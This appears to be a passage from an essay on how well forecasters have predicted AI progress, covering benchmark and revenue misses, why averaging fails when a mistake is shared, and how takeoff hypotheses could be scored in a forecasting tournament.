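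Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a large gain, but the median still didn't beat the extended trend.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The more recent record is similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a year and a half of forecasts with what had happened by October. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

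| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems: 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability: 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue: $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
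| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem: about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd traces his misses to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay on the faster trend or fall back, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also underrated small gains on hard tests, where a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling and three more doublings would bring the score to 32%.

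Forecasting halfway between two plausible trends was reasonable at the time, and one wrong guess about the trend could produce several of these misses. The company leaders know about unreleased models, but their better record is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who always predict fast progress will have a good record in any period when progress is fast. Forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

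Todd made some of his forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its late 2025 survey was about AI research and development. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. (A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.)

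The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups on the panel expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that superforecasters had changed their forecasts more. On one question, they now expected faster progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Both dates may still be too late, because Todd expects AI to reach about six hours by the end of 2026, less than half a doubling short of eight.

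The median expert also expected a majority of the panel to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, provided that they agree on it at all this century. Erdil, who took the slower side against Kokotajlo, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The two forecasts use different definitions, but the podcast debate seems to have left out the views of many experts who expect slower progress than either man.

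One crowd predicted AI test scores well but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its social media posts, half of whom expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, and slightly too optimistic about a software engineering test. But they expected annualised revenue from three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Respondents with short timelines were no more accurate than those with long ones.

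### Why averaging did not help

Averaging reduces error when people make different mistakes, but it cannot remove a mistake that everybody shares. In the tribes experiment, averaging and coherentizing together cut the analysts' error by 61%.

Suppose a benchmark score will turn out to be 80%. Each forecaster makes an individual error, typically of 20 points in either direction. They also all assume that progress will return to an older, slower trend, which lowers every forecast by 40 points. If the individual errors are independent, the typical error of an average of *n* forecasts is √(40² + 20²/*n*) points.

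| Forecasts averaged | Typical error without the shared mistake | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 45 points |
| 10 | 6 points | 40 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 40 points |

Averaging 100 people's forecasts removes 90% of the error if they don't share the mistake, but about 10% if they do. The larger group also looks more trustworthy than it is. Its average will be close to 40%, which is 40 points from the true answer, but a statistician who looked only at how much the forecasts vary would calculate a margin of error of about four points either way.

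Pushing the average away from 50%, which helped the Good Judgment Project, would make a shared mistake worse. Doubling the log odds of the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad medal gives about 0.06%. The adjustment assumes that people agree because they have separate evidence, but they may agree because they all read the same evidence the same way.

Good forecasting habits may have caused some of the shared error. One of the Good Judgment Project's training courses warned people against predicting too much change, and another told them to start from how often similar events had happened. Both are sound advice for elections and border clashes, where the status quo usually holds. Scores on AI benchmarks have been changing quickly for years, so their past rate of change was a better starting point than the past score.

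Recruiting people who think differently helps more than recruiting extra people who think alike, provided they are also good forecasters. Enlarging a team doesn't help if most of the new members forecast poorly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest between professional forecasters and AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI systems came so close to ten professionals that chance could easily explain the gap, but a team of all 274 systems did far worse.

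### What a tournament on takeoff could score

Forecasters learn from being wrong, but feedback on their takeoff forecasts may come too late to help. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, which will be after takeoff if Kokotajlo is right about 2027.

For questions about dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to take care over questions that nobody can check for decades. But if everyone shares a mistake, the person who predicts that mistake best gets the best score. People with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, which could be a sign of good judgement. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and Hadshar suggests this could be because they are a small social group whose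 members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

People who forecast short-run questions well may not be the ones to trust on long-run questions. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because there were only 38 questions and most were about other subjects. But nobody can yet use the scores to choose between the sceptics and the concerned.

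Organisers also find it hard to write questions about what people dispute. The institute designed its late 2025 survey to examine the idea that AI research could set off an explosion of capabilities, but the results it highlighted concerned coding scores, the hiring of junior staff, company valuations and data-centre capacity. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts of large data centres by the end of 2030, which fits an explosion or a slow build about equally well. Some panellists attributed high valuations and rapid construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue, so people with similar forecasts could hold nearly opposite views of AI.

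In an earlier survey, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and that everyone would recognise it, should answer 25% for rapid progress, but so should someone who is certain that progress will be moderate and expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. titotal published an explanation of the error and the institute revised its report, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

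Conditional questions can address the dispute more directly. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning a two-year period, ending by the start of 2029, in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

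The forecasters then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5. High scores on day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, because many already expected such scores by 2027. A single good test may therefore be enough to bring superforecasters and specialists close to agreement on the speed of takeoff, at least if AI does well on it.

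The two groups remained far apart on the consequences. The specialists' median probability was over 18% for each of several extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, while the superforecasters' was less than 0.5%. Imagining a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. It resembles the gap in the adversarial collaboration. All these medians are fragile because they come from 18 people, some of whose estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

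The best reply to the poor record on AI is that people know about it only because the forecasters gave numbers and dates. Nobody could have scored a statement that AI would "continue to improve steadily". Numbers also let forecasters notice and correct their mistakes, as the institute's panel had begun to do by the spring and the AI Futures Project did after METR's report.

### Scoring the rows of a matrix

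Tournaments have better evidence of accuracy than matrices do, but the Good Judgment Project had no experimental group that filled in a matrix, so the two have not been compared directly. On AI, even tournament methods have struggled to beat simple trend extrapolation. A matrix makes it easier to see why someone believes what they do. Tournament forecasters can also write out their reasons, as they did in 2022, but the median forecast doesn't include them.

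If no answer will arrive before a decision, a tournament becomes an opinion survey with careful wording. It still gives a government a probability to plan with, which an inconsistency score does not. The matrix gives it a list of things to watch. Analysts could turn that list into a tournament:

1. Choose observations that would separate the hypotheses and that nobody has made yet.
2. Write each as a question with a deadline, a data source and a threshold.
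3. Ask every forecaster for the probability of each hypothesis, and of the event under each hypothesis.
4. Ask separately for the overall probability of the event, and score it when the answer is known.

A second speed-up at OpenAI was worth watching for under the earlier matrix. Forecasters could be asked whether OpenAI's models will improve at least 1.5 times as fast during 2027 as during 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The probabilistic version of the matrix gave explosion 35%, slow build 36%, fade 20% and jump 8%. The illustrative chances of a speed-up in those scenarios were 70%, 50%, 10% and 30%, respectively, which makes the overall probability about 47%. A forecaster who accepts these numbers but answers 20% when asked directly has contradicted themselves, and can look for the mistake before any data arrive.

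Someone certain of explosion should forecast 70%, and someone certain of fade should forecast 10%. Their Brier scores would be 0.18 and 1.62 if the speed-up happens, and 0.98 and 0.02 if it doesn't. One result could be luck, so the organisers would need a dozen or more questions that do not all depend on the same benchmark. Deadlines every few months would give the forecasters time to learn. Someone with the right hypothesis could also score badly because they misjudged what it implied. If forecasters write down the chances under each hypothesis beforehand, it is harder for them to use that excuse every time.

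Some of the most useful rows cannot become public questions yet because AI companies do not publish the figures that would best distinguish an explosion from a slow build. An outside evaluator with access to those figures, such as METR, could agree on a threshold in advance and then publish only whether it was met.
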